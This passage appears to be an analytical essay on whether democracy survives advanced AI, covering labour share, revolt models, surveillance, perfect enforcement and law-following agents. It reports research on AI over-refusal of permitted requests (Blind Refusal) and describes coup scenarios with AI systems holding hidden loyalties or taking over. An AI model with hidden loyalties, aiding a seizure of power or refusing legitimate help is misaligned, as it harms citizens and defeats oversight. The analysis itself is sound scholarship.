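Goldstein and Salib are right that taxing AI differs from selling oil. Their reply also shows that mass unemployment need not lead to mass poverty if votes still decide what the government does, but whether they would is the point in dispute. In Przeworski's account of democracy, the side in power accepts defeat partly because it fears what its opponents could do if it refused. If most citizens can no longer strike, refuse taxes or refuse to serve, something else has to make the government accept losing an election.

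The comparison between AI owners and strikers has another weakness. A government cannot easily make an arrested striker do skilled work in prison, but it can seize a data centre and keep it running, at least if it has the passwords and a person or AI that can operate it. Owners' ability to withhold revenue therefore depends on courts that protect their property, and a government willing to cancel elections might also ignore the courts.

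Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possible patterns of AGI ownership, and whether a government would still need its people depends on the pattern. A government that owns a single dominant AGI resembles an oil state because it needs few people's cooperation to collect the income, even though that income comes from inside the country. Norway shows that resource wealth does not have to make a government unresponsive, but this is only limited reassurance because Norway's government still needs its people in other ways. Norwegians had been voting for generations when the country found oil, and they still do most of its work, pay income tax and staff its police and army.

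If a few companies own the AI, they, rather than the public, can withhold a great deal. Carvalho warns that such companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to critical services. Competition would help, since a government could turn to another supplier. Voters could still try to expropriate the companies, but the companies would have strong reasons to stop them.

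The more unequal a society is, the more its richest members stand to lose from democracy. If owners of capital receive half of national income and pay 40 percent of it in tax, redistribution costs them 20 percent of national income. If they receive 95 percent, the same tax rate costs them 38 percent. This is why widespread demand for redistribution, which reassures Goldstein and Salib, is also one of von Knebel's main reasons for expecting elites to turn against democracy.

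Ordinary people would be in the best position if many cheap, widely owned models could do most of the valuable work. The government would then depend on millions of taxpayers, much as it does now, although their AI systems would still be vulnerable to seizure if most ran in a few large data centres. If billions of AI agents owned themselves and sold their own labour, the government would depend on the AIs. Human votes would then matter as long as the AIs wanted them to, or as long as the AIs' own rights depended on the laws that protected those votes.

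People can influence ownership while they still have leverage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, and want governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue from taxes on wages, but a later government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and stop making payments to them. If people were given shares in AI companies, the government would at least have to take those away openly.

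### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when new technology threatens them. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that would slow it down, and that society in their account slides towards disaster without much organised opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, because people would interpret what was happening to them, form movements and fight back, and others who depended on the AI industry for their living would defend it.

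His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. The effects could also vary by country, since the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could use its control of the economy to slow AI down or to manage what people say about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

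Jedlička suggests that the reaction to very powerful AI could come before the technology. In what he calls a *social singularity*, people expect such AI to arrive soon and respond strongly enough to change whether or how it does. If so, predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

This is a serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but it is less persuasive as a reason to expect people to win. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee escaping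 this one.

The timing of public objection matters more than whether people would object. A slow loss of influence gives them time to notice and respond, which a sudden coup would not. But they would need to respond while the government still needed them, when services might be improving and elections might look normal. People tend to organise when they are worse off, and by then they may have less to bargain with.

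### What workers' falling share of income shows

Workers' pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output, in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits took a record share.

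A separate official series, which covers businesses outside farming, shows a similar pattern. Workers' share of output fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8 percent in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

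Most of this decline happened before current AI existed. Workers' share had been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Scheid (2026) attributes at least part of the latest drop to AI adoption, which is plausible, but the drop is only a few percentage points so far.

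Another problem with the figures is that they measure workers' pay, while workers' political leverage depends on what would stop if they stayed at home. If every American worker did so tomorrow, the country would lose far more than half its output, because most machines and software still need people. Labour's share could fall much further without making the government any less dependent on workers.

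The figures also don't show whether politicians now pay less attention to voters. To find out, researchers would have to compare government policy with voters' preferences over many years, and separate the effect of AI from those of weaker unions and richer donors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, which would help with the economic half of the problem. For the political half, a more informative measure would be how many people a government needs to collect its taxes and police its streets, and how quickly that number is falling.

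## Could people still resist or remove a ruler?

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might still have reason to fear them. Rulers have often made concessions to avoid revolution, and people have sometimes won the vote this way. AI could weaken the threat of revolution by making protests easier to stop and soldiers easier to replace.

### How the threat of revolt can win the vote

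During the nineteenth century, rich elites in Britain and several other countries gave the vote to poorer people, even though the new voters were likely to raise taxes on the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites could not just pay poor people to stay calm, because nobody would have believed the payments would last. Unrest is most dangerous at particular times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and an elite that still holds power can stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so it was a more believable promise of future redistribution.

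Suppose a country produces a long-run average of 100 a year, of which the poor get 40 and the elite 60. In one year out of four the poor are able to revolt, and if they do, they always win. The fighting destroys part of the economy but leaves the poor with an average of 70 a year. The elite could offer them an extra 40 in each dangerous year, but would have no reason to pay in the other three. That offer averages only 10 a year and brings the poor up to 50, so they revolt. If the poor had the vote, they could secure a transfer of 35 every year. That would give them 75, and they would have no reason to revolt. The elite would get 25 instead of 60, but a revolt would leave them with nothing.

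People who can threaten revolt more often may be less likely to get the vote. If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, the same payments would bring them up to 72, and the elite could prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state in the 1880s while its elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

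British politicians were fairly open about why they extended the vote. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced his reform bill in 1831, he said nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. The next major extension, in 1867, followed an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

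The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) reviewed tests of the theory when it awarded the two economists a Nobel prize. In one test, Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were substantially more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries. This is good evidence that fear mattered, because a revolution abroad changes what rulers expect without changing much else at home. Haggard and Kaufman looked at around 60 moves to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found that more than half involved the kind of conflict the theory describes.

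Treisman studied 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800. Popular mobilisation came before at least three-quarters of them, but he thinks rulers deliberately chose democracy in only about a third and lost control through their own mistakes in the rest. The Academy objects that he defines mistakes very broadly. This dispute may not matter much for what AI would change, since crowds usually mobilised first whoever is right.

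### What happens when revolt stops working

Now suppose AI surveillance and policing cut a revolt's chance of success to 10 percent, and that failed rebels end up with 20. A revolt would then get the poor 25 on average (a tenth of 70 plus nine-tenths of 20). That is less than the 40 they started with, so they are better off not revolting, and the elite don't have to concede anything.

A much smaller change would still lose them the vote. With these numbers, revolt is better than accepting occasional payments only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of success. Between 40 and 60 percent, the elite can prevent revolt with payments alone. Below 40 percent, it doesn't need to pay at all. AI could therefore change what rulers offer without making revolt impossible, or even very unlikely to succeed.

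Most of the leading AI countries outside China are already democracies, and in the original model nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped this assumption in later work, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes. In the example, the elite gets 25 under democracy and would get 60 if it could cancel elections without facing resistance, so it would gain from any coup that cost it less than 35 a year. Voters could promise to keep taxes low, but the elite would have no reason to trust them, because they could raise taxes once the danger of a coup had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why several Latin American countries kept switching between democracy and dictatorship in the twentieth century.

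Elites may also leave elections in place and get their way by other means. After the American Civil War, formerly enslaved men in the South gained the vote, but landowners kept much of the plantation economy going by restricting workers' movement, intimidating them and eventually taking away their vote. The abolition of slavery was formally one of the largest reforms in American history, but it achieved far less than it should have because the people it was meant to help could not defend it.

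In the Academy's simplified version of the theory, an elite that could make binding promises would never extend the vote, because promising poor people an income would cost it less and still prevent unrest. AI that enforced such promises might therefore leave poor people with a reliable income but no power to change anything else.

### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Most of the evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined local police forces' purchases of facial recognition since the early 2010s. Police buy it where they expect trouble, and purchases rose in the three months after local unrest, so simply comparing places that had more of it with places that had less would have been unreliable. To get around this, the study used the weather, which can make protest more likely and which police cannot control.

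Where the police had already bought more facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest. An increase in facial recognition of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras cut it by half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result is unlikely to be explained just by well-run places having more technology and fewer protests. Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

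The estimate of a quarter is rough. In the basic analysis, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues say they are not attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

Newer work suggests that identifying people matters more than watching them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. They reduced protest within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it slightly further away. The proposed explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows.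 The link between facial recognition and fewer protests is only a correlation, but Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras did little without facial recognition.

Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite the 2022 movement against Covid lockdowns, which spread despite heavy censorship and ended with open criticism of the national leadership. They argue that surveillance makes organising harder but does nothing about grievances such as unpaid wages or demolished homes. They also say that recorded protests have kept rising as digital control has tightened.

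Recent figures complicate that last claim. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) logged 1,392 protests and other acts of dissent from July to September 2025, up 45 percent on the year before. But *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) logged 846 from April to June 2026, down 45 percent. It attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, and estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. The count therefore cannot show whether people are protesting less or outsiders are hearing about fewer protests. Hiding protests would also weaken them, because people are more likely to join a movement if they know that others have.

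The number of protests is a poor measure of whether people could remove their rulers. Homeowners and workers led 60 percent of the protests in the 2026 count, and the homeowners' complaints were increasingly about property management. A government can tolerate many disputes over service charges as long as none turns into a movement to replace it.

Surveillance can also stop people from speaking long before they think of protesting. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa's study of Kazakhstan, found that surveillance increased self-censorship by 3.3 percentage points on average. The effect was small, but it came entirely from people who followed foreign media, who are among the most likely to notice a government's mistakes and tell others about them.

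Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are becoming authoritarian and lack China's network of local officials and informers. Governments in these countries can now buy some of the surveillance capacity that China spent decades building. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), researchers found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes an analysis of 1,636 facial-recognition deals, which found that autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy from China, especially in years of unrest.

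Democracies could build surveillance systems with considerable public support. In 2022, Karpa and a colleague asked 1,000 Americans about a government system combining facial recognition with official databases. Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that about 41 percent approved even when told that the system could identify people at unauthorised protests. He warns of a "ratchet effect", because a later government can use the system against its opponents and nobody can take back the data already collected.

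### How often do protest movements win?

About 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed, according to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. Its director, Erica Chenoweth, calls the decline in their success rate "puzzling" because civil resistance has become more popular over the same period. The decline began well before today's AI, so AI cannot be the whole explanation and may not be a large part of it.

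The older evidence for nonviolence may also have been weaker than it seemed. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, an influential book, reported that peaceful campaigns had a large advantage over violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed its data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective. They stress that this does not mean peaceful protest backfires.

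If movements win only one time in ten, the poor in the earlier example would do better to stay at home. People join anyway because they are angry, think their own chances are better, or consider it right. This gives the poor a little more influence than they have in the model. An elite that expected a revolt with a 10 percent chance of costing it everything would pay up to 6 a year (a tenth of its 60) to avoid it, or somewhat more if the fighting did damage, but it still would not grant a vote that cost it 35.

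Removing a ruler may not lead to lasting reform. Breza Race Maksimovic's *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026) argues that movements can still topple dictators but struggle to secure democracy afterwards, partly because regimes have adapted. Chenoweth and Cebul's *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026) raises a similar concern about recent youth uprisings in countries such as Peru, Nepal and Madagascar. In Madagascar, an army unit sided with the protesters in October 2025 and the president fled, but the unit's colonel then took power.

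### What if rulers no longer needed soldiers?

As in Madagascar, the outcome often depends on whether the soldiers and officials a ruler relies on carry out his orders. Each of them also considers what the others will do, so a general who doubts that anyone will follow him has good reason not to attempt a coup. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

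They describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection. In the simplest, leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. This could happen without a plot. A head of state who is already the lawful commander of the armed forces might ask for military AI that follows his orders, and during a crisis few people might insist on deciding what it should do if those orders were illegal.

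AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while serving one person, such as the head of the company that built them. This would be easier if AI did most of the work of developing new AI, because few people would be able to notice. Finally, a handful of executives or officials could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Each of these dangers makes the others worse. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that weaker systems would not detect.

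This would matter even if an army were only partly automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. The danger would also continue after the new ruler took power, since he could then replace the people who had helped him.

These arguments are about what the technology would make possible, and their scenarios are hypothetical. Their most doubtful assumption is that legislatures, courts and rival officials would let one person control so much military AI. Forethought itself expects close scrutiny of military systems. But governments have often accepted weaker safeguards in wartime, and a single lapse might be enough to give one person that control.

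### Could citizens become more dangerous too?

Goldstein and Salib doubt that rulers will necessarily have less to fear. They cite Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. If so, leaders might have more reason than they do today to share power and wealth.

For this to help, citizens would need weapons that worked against the government's AI and threatened rulers without threatening everybody else. Citizens could not credibly demand a fair election by threatening to release a plague, because it would kill them too. They would also have to obtain the weapons before the government could stop them. Bostrom himself discussed extremely intrusive surveillance as a way to cope with a vulnerable world.

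Making revolt easy would also endanger good governments. If a thousand determined people could bring down any government, one that had just won 60 percent of the vote would be no safer than a dictatorship. With a 5 percent chance of being overthrown each year, a good government would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years, and any reform that took longer would probably fail. General strikes and mass demonstrations are safer in this respect because they need many people, which gives majorities an advantage over small groups. Cheap weapons would reduce that advantage.

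### Could AI refuse to help?

Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI agents may have goals of their own. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers with AI might have to bargain with it. If the agents owned very little, they might want high taxes and generous payments, much as poor people did in the nineteenth century.

AI agents could force concessions from a ruler only if they wanted something the ruler could withhold, could jointly refuse to work, and were hard to retrain or replace. Even then, humans might not benefit. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite shares power with whoever can threaten it. If AI agents were the ones who could, they might get the vote while ordinary people got nothing. Agents strong enough to force concessions might also be strong enough to take over.

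A safer possibility is to build AI that obeys its commanders in most things but refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Forethought recommends this and expects pressure for it. Such systems could refuse more reliably than soldiers, who may obey an illegal order because they fear punishment.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about this, and an AI system would have to choose between them, perhaps knowing little about what was happening elsewhere. Military leaders might not trust it to make that choice. A ruler could also use other AI systems to write legal justifications that the first system would accept.

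Another problem is that copies of the same AI system tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 military units, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. If they all run the same AI, it could be as high as 90 percent. The plotter could also test a copy in private beforehand, which would be very hard to do with human soldiers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. With five systems that decided independently, the chance that all of them obeyed would fall to 59 percent, still far higher than with 100 independent groups of people.

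AI systems that refuse a ruler's orders could protect reform only if outside experts could check them for hidden loyalties and the ruler could not retrain them afterwards. The law would also have to stay worth obeying, because a ruler who controlled the legislature could make his orders legal first, and AI that refused only unlawful orders would then carry them out.

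## What happens to reform when laws can no longer be broken?

People who can neither vote a bad law away nor overthrow the government that made it have usually still been able to break it. Some do so quietly and hope that nobody notices. Others practice civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and accepting the punishment in order to get it changed. Both depend on being able to break the law. AI could bring the authorities much closer to *perfect enforcement*, in which they would detect every breach or make breaches impossible.

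### How lawbreaking changes the law

Lawbreakers can show that a forbidden practice is harmless. If thousands of people have ignored a ban for years without disaster, that is good evidence against supporters who predict disaster without it. Lawbreakers also give courts cases to decide. American courts will generally hear a challenge to a law only from someone it affects, and a person facing prosecution plainly qualifies.

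Officials and juries can also decline to punish. In eighteenth-century England, the penalty for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was death, so juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s. Many have since repealed them. Repeal was probably easier because by then it changed very little in practice.

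Most lawbreaking does nothing of the kind. Burglars have not persuaded anyone that burglary should be legal.

### The lunch-counter sit-ins

In 1960, many shops in the American South sold goods to Black customers but would not serve them at the lunch counter. On 1 February, four Black students sat down at the whites-only counter of a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for coffee. The staff refused to serve them, but nobody arrested them, and they stayed until the shop closed. More students came the next day, hundreds had joined by the end of the week, and by the end of March the sit-ins had spread to more than 50 cities.

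Police elsewhere were less patient. In Nashville on 27 February, white youths attacked the protesters, and the police arrested about 80 protesters and none of the attackers. Many of those convicted went to jail rather than pay a fine. The arrests won the students sympathy, Black residents boycotted the city-centre shops, and Nashville's lunch counters began serving Black customers in May. The Greensboro Woolworth's followed in July. People who thought integrated lunch counters could not work in the South could now see them working.

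The arrests also produced test cases. In 1963 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of ten people who had sat at a counter in Greenville, South Carolina, where a local law required restaurants to separate the races. Congress banned segregation in restaurants nationwide in July 1964. That December, the Court held that the new law ended sit-in prosecutions still under way, much as repeal had ended the Prohibition cases. The sit-ins were only one cause of the law, which followed four more years of marches, boycotts and violence.

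Most Black southerners could not vote in 1960, so they had little hope of electing better legislators. Custers says that under both American segregation and South African apartheid, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves.

The students benefited from imperfect enforcement in Greensboro, where the protest had time to grow before the police stepped in. But they never tried to avoid detection, and arrests helped them in Nashville. Above all, they needed to be physically able to sit down.

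### Punishing every breach and preventing it

Rich (2013), in *Should we make crime impossible?*, distinguishes telling people they "shouldn't" do something from making it so they "can't". A speed camera is an example of the first, because drivers can still speed and pay the fine. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) gives an example of the second, a control module that keeps a car within the speed limit whatever the driver wants. He contrasts it with a concrete speed bump, which a driver can still take too fast with some damage to the car.

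Suppose the Woolworth's in Greensboro had installed a barrier that recognised faces and let only white customers reach the counter. Four students standing in front of it would have broken no law. The police would have had nobody to arrest, the courts no convictions to review, and the shop would have gone on serving lunch. The students could still have picketed outside, but they would have lost their most effective form of protest.

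Punishing every breach would do less damage to open protest, though it could still do a lot. The Nashville students were able to fill the jail and state their case in court. If the city had taken the fines from their bank accounts, they could not have filled the jail, and they would have had to appeal to state their case.

Perfect detection would be much worse for people who break the law quietly. In countries that outlawed sex between men, many gay men lived for decades without being arrested, and relatives and friends who knew them had reason to doubt that the law was right. If the police had detected every offence, many of these men would have been in prison, where they could have changed far fewer minds.

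### Does the law need people to break it?

Lawyers have usually objected to mass surveillance because it sweeps in innocent people and scares others away from doing legal things. Both objections weaken as AI gets more accurate, and would almost disappear if a system stopped only real offenders and everyone knew it was reliable. Anyone who still objected would have to find some value in being able to break the law. Some legal scholars have therefore argued for a right to violate the law, which courts could use to limit technology that forces compliance.

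Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron, but it makes more sense as a right to remain *able* to break a law and then face the punishment. Germany's Constitutional Court came somewhere near this idea in a 2018 decision on number-plate scanning, when it said that members of a free community should not constantly have to account for their own righteousness.

Custers bases his own case on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection acts on small differences in DNA, and species with more genetic variation tend to survive better. In law, he thinks, the variation comes from disobedience, patchy enforcement and the discretion of police and judges. Legislators and courts then select among these deviations. If enforcement were perfect, they would miss signs that a rule had become unfair, and the legal system would grow rigid. He admits that evolution is not the same as improvement and that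 most deviations, like most mutations, are not beneficial.

The analogy has other problems. Legislators can think of an alternative to a law and try it, while an antelope cannot choose to have longer legs. Custers himself reports that Dutch laws change every five years on average, and presumably few of those changes needed anyone to break the law first. Laws can also vary from place to place without anyone breaking them, as when American states adopted different liquor laws after Prohibition. Selection is an even bigger problem, because a law survives if it suits the people with the power to change it, whether or not it is fair. Segregation laws, for example, suited an electorate that was almost entirely white.

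His argument is therefore strongest for laws whose victims have no lawful way to show that something else would work. Even for these laws, he would give discretion to officials, not citizens. He suggests that officers who decline to enforce a rule should have to explain why. He also takes up the legal scholar Timo Rademacher's idea that society should decide which rules need unconditional compliance and which should not be perfectly enforced. The Nashville police had plenty of discretion and used it against the students. A duty to explain themselves would at least have left a record of why they arrested none of the attackers.

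### Could complete enforcement get bad laws repealed sooner?

President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster describes a modern version of this view before rejecting it. If cameras caught every driver who went one mile per hour over the speed limit, he suggests, the complaints would push politicians to raise it. As things are, many drivers go a little faster than the law allows and have no reason to ask for a change.

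On this view, patchy enforcement protects bad laws by sparing the people who could repeal them. During Prohibition, a bootlegger named George Cassiday sold liquor to members of Congress for years from inside their office buildings. They might have been more willing to support repeal if they had been unable to buy alcohol themselves. Patchy enforcement also gives officials arbitrary power, because when nearly everyone has broken some law, the police can find a charge against anybody they dislike. Machines that enforced the law against everyone would take that power away.

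This is a strong argument, but Prohibition supports it only partly. Gangs and bribery helped turn Americans against the ban, and both existed because so many people were breaking it. If nobody had been able to drink, Prohibition's supporters could have called it a complete success.

Voters who dislike strict enforcement may also try to weaken the enforcement instead of changing the law. In 2018, the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic cameras. According to Custers, supporters of the ban thought that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with speeding. They were asking for the old arrangement, in which the speed limit stays the same and most people ignore it.

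Whether full enforcement leads to reform depends largely on who can vote. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, 600 of whom regularly break a law that the other 400 support. The police catch 50 of them a year, mostly in one poor district, and the other 550 have little reason to care. If cameras start catching all 600, a majority will favor repeal. But if only 100 voters break the law, catching them all leaves 100 angry people who can no longer ignore the law and are still outvoted. If those 100 cannot vote, they have even less power to change it.

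Complete enforcement is therefore likely to speed up repeal when it reaches people with votes or influence whom the law had spared. Enforcing segregation more strictly would have done little to speed its repeal, because lawmakers had designed it to restrict people other than themselves. Enforcement would also have to cover the powerful. A government that could exempt its own officials and friends would be enforcing the law as selectively as before, and everyone else would have fewer ways to avoid it.

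### A separate instruction for each person

Strict enforcement also unites people against a law more easily when they are all under the same law, but AI could make it possible to give each person different rules. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have described *microdirectives*, instructions tailored to one person in one situation. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Legislators would set only the general aim, such as safe roads, and AI would work out what each person had to do.

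Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, see an early form of this in the copyright notices that automated systems already send, telling websites to remove particular material or prove that it is lawful. They expect such instructions to be hard to challenge. Defendants in American drink-driving cases have often struggled to get access to breathalyser software, and an AI system that interpreted all of the law would be far more complicated. Penney and Schneier want laws requiring such systems to be explainable, and would limit automated personal instructions to areas such as routine administration, where they are less likely to frighten people out of speaking or acting freely.

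Günther worries that personal instructions would destroy solidarity between citizens. Each citizen would know only their own instructions, while the state would know everyone's. If a general speed limit of 30 is too low, every driver on the road can see that, and they can complain together. A driver whose personal limit is 24 cannot tell whether the system is unfair or she is a worse driver than she thought. Publishing the method and the pattern of results would help, since journalists could then check whether some groups were being treated more harshly.

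Günther also fears that people who never have to decide whether to follow a rule will lose the habit of judging rules. He supports this with philosophical argument, and it is hard to know how large the effect would be. Drivers whose cars cannot speed would still have plenty of other moral decisions to make. Günther treats this as a matter of degree and finds it hard to object to devices that stop speeding or drunk driving. The best argument for personalised rules is that they would fit people better and so leave less to reform, but somebody still has to choose the rules' aims and could choose the wrong ones.

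### AI agents that refuse to break the law

AI could also limit lawbreaking without the police, if people came to rely on AI agents that refused to do anything illegal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their users tell them not to. The paper is most concerned with agents that work for governments. In one example, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner could sue a human warden. But if an AI system did the same where the state had strong legal immunity, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the system to be incapable of giving such an order.

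Law-following AI agents could help reform as well as prevent abuse, because officials often obstruct changes they dislike. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, nearly all Black children in the Deep South still attended them. Law-following agents in charge of admissions would have admitted these children to white schools.

However, citizens' agents might be just as obedient. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want AI to obey every law perfectly, and they cite Custers for the view that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. In a later workshop report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare automatic compliance to perfect enforcement and warn that it could give real force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply so strictly.

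An agent also needs a way to decide what is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having it predict how a court would rule. In early 1960, such an agent would probably have predicted that southern courts would convict the students, as they did. It would then have refused to help with protests that later led the Supreme Court to overturn some of those convictions.

AI systems already refuse many requests for help in breaking rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used AI to help write 1,290 test cases. Most were requests for help in getting around a rule that was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or illegitimate, or that the user had a good reason to break. Across 18 versions of models available in early 2026, the models did not help with about 75 percent of these requests, or with about 60 percent of those that involved no knowledge that was dangerous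 in its own right. They helped least often when the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to break it, a group that included civil disobedience. They helped with under a quarter of those requests.

A model that refuses less is not necessarily better at telling good rules from bad ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests to get round bad rules, the most of any model, but also with a third of the requests to get round good ones. These models are no longer the newest. A refusal to give advice is also only a small obstacle, since people can break a law without a chatbot's help, as the Greensboro students did. Refusals would matter more if AI agents handled the messages, transport and money that a protest movement needs.

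AI agents that decided for themselves which laws to obey would bring other dangers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that a well-aligned system should clearly refuse to follow some unjust laws, but is less definite about others, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. It warns that letting AI pick and choose could erode the rule of law, and suggests international human rights as one possible standard.

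It may be better to hold governments' AI agents to a stricter standard than citizens' agents. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest where it exercises government power, and they are unsure about other uses. A police department's agents would then have to obey the courts, while a student's agent could help her organise an illegal sit-in, and she would answer for it in court herself. But governments would have to write these rules, and those with the most to fear from civil disobedience would have the most reason to hold citizens' agents to the stricter standard instead.

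## Could AI enforce a constitution indefinitely?

A government that writes strict rules for AI agents will eventually lose office, and its successors can rewrite them. Even constitutions, which their authors usually mean to last, seldom do. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last about 19 years, the same limit Jefferson wanted to impose on them. Those that were fairly easy to amend tended to last longer.

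If half of the surviving constitutions failed every 19 years, about one in 40 would last a century and one in 1,500 would last two. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need a yearly risk of failure about 50,000 times lower. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make such a low risk possible.

They argue that people could store detailed goals without losing any information, then build institutions out of AI systems that kept pursuing those goals. They also argue that if such an institution had uncontested military and economic superiority, making it a *dominant institution*, it could stop anyone from disrupting it. Their argument is about what would be feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would do it.

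They consider the storage and disruption parts solid and are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might change. They are most confident about a society lasting millions of years on Earth, because it could stop developing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that even a trillion-year society is possible.

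### Storing a goal

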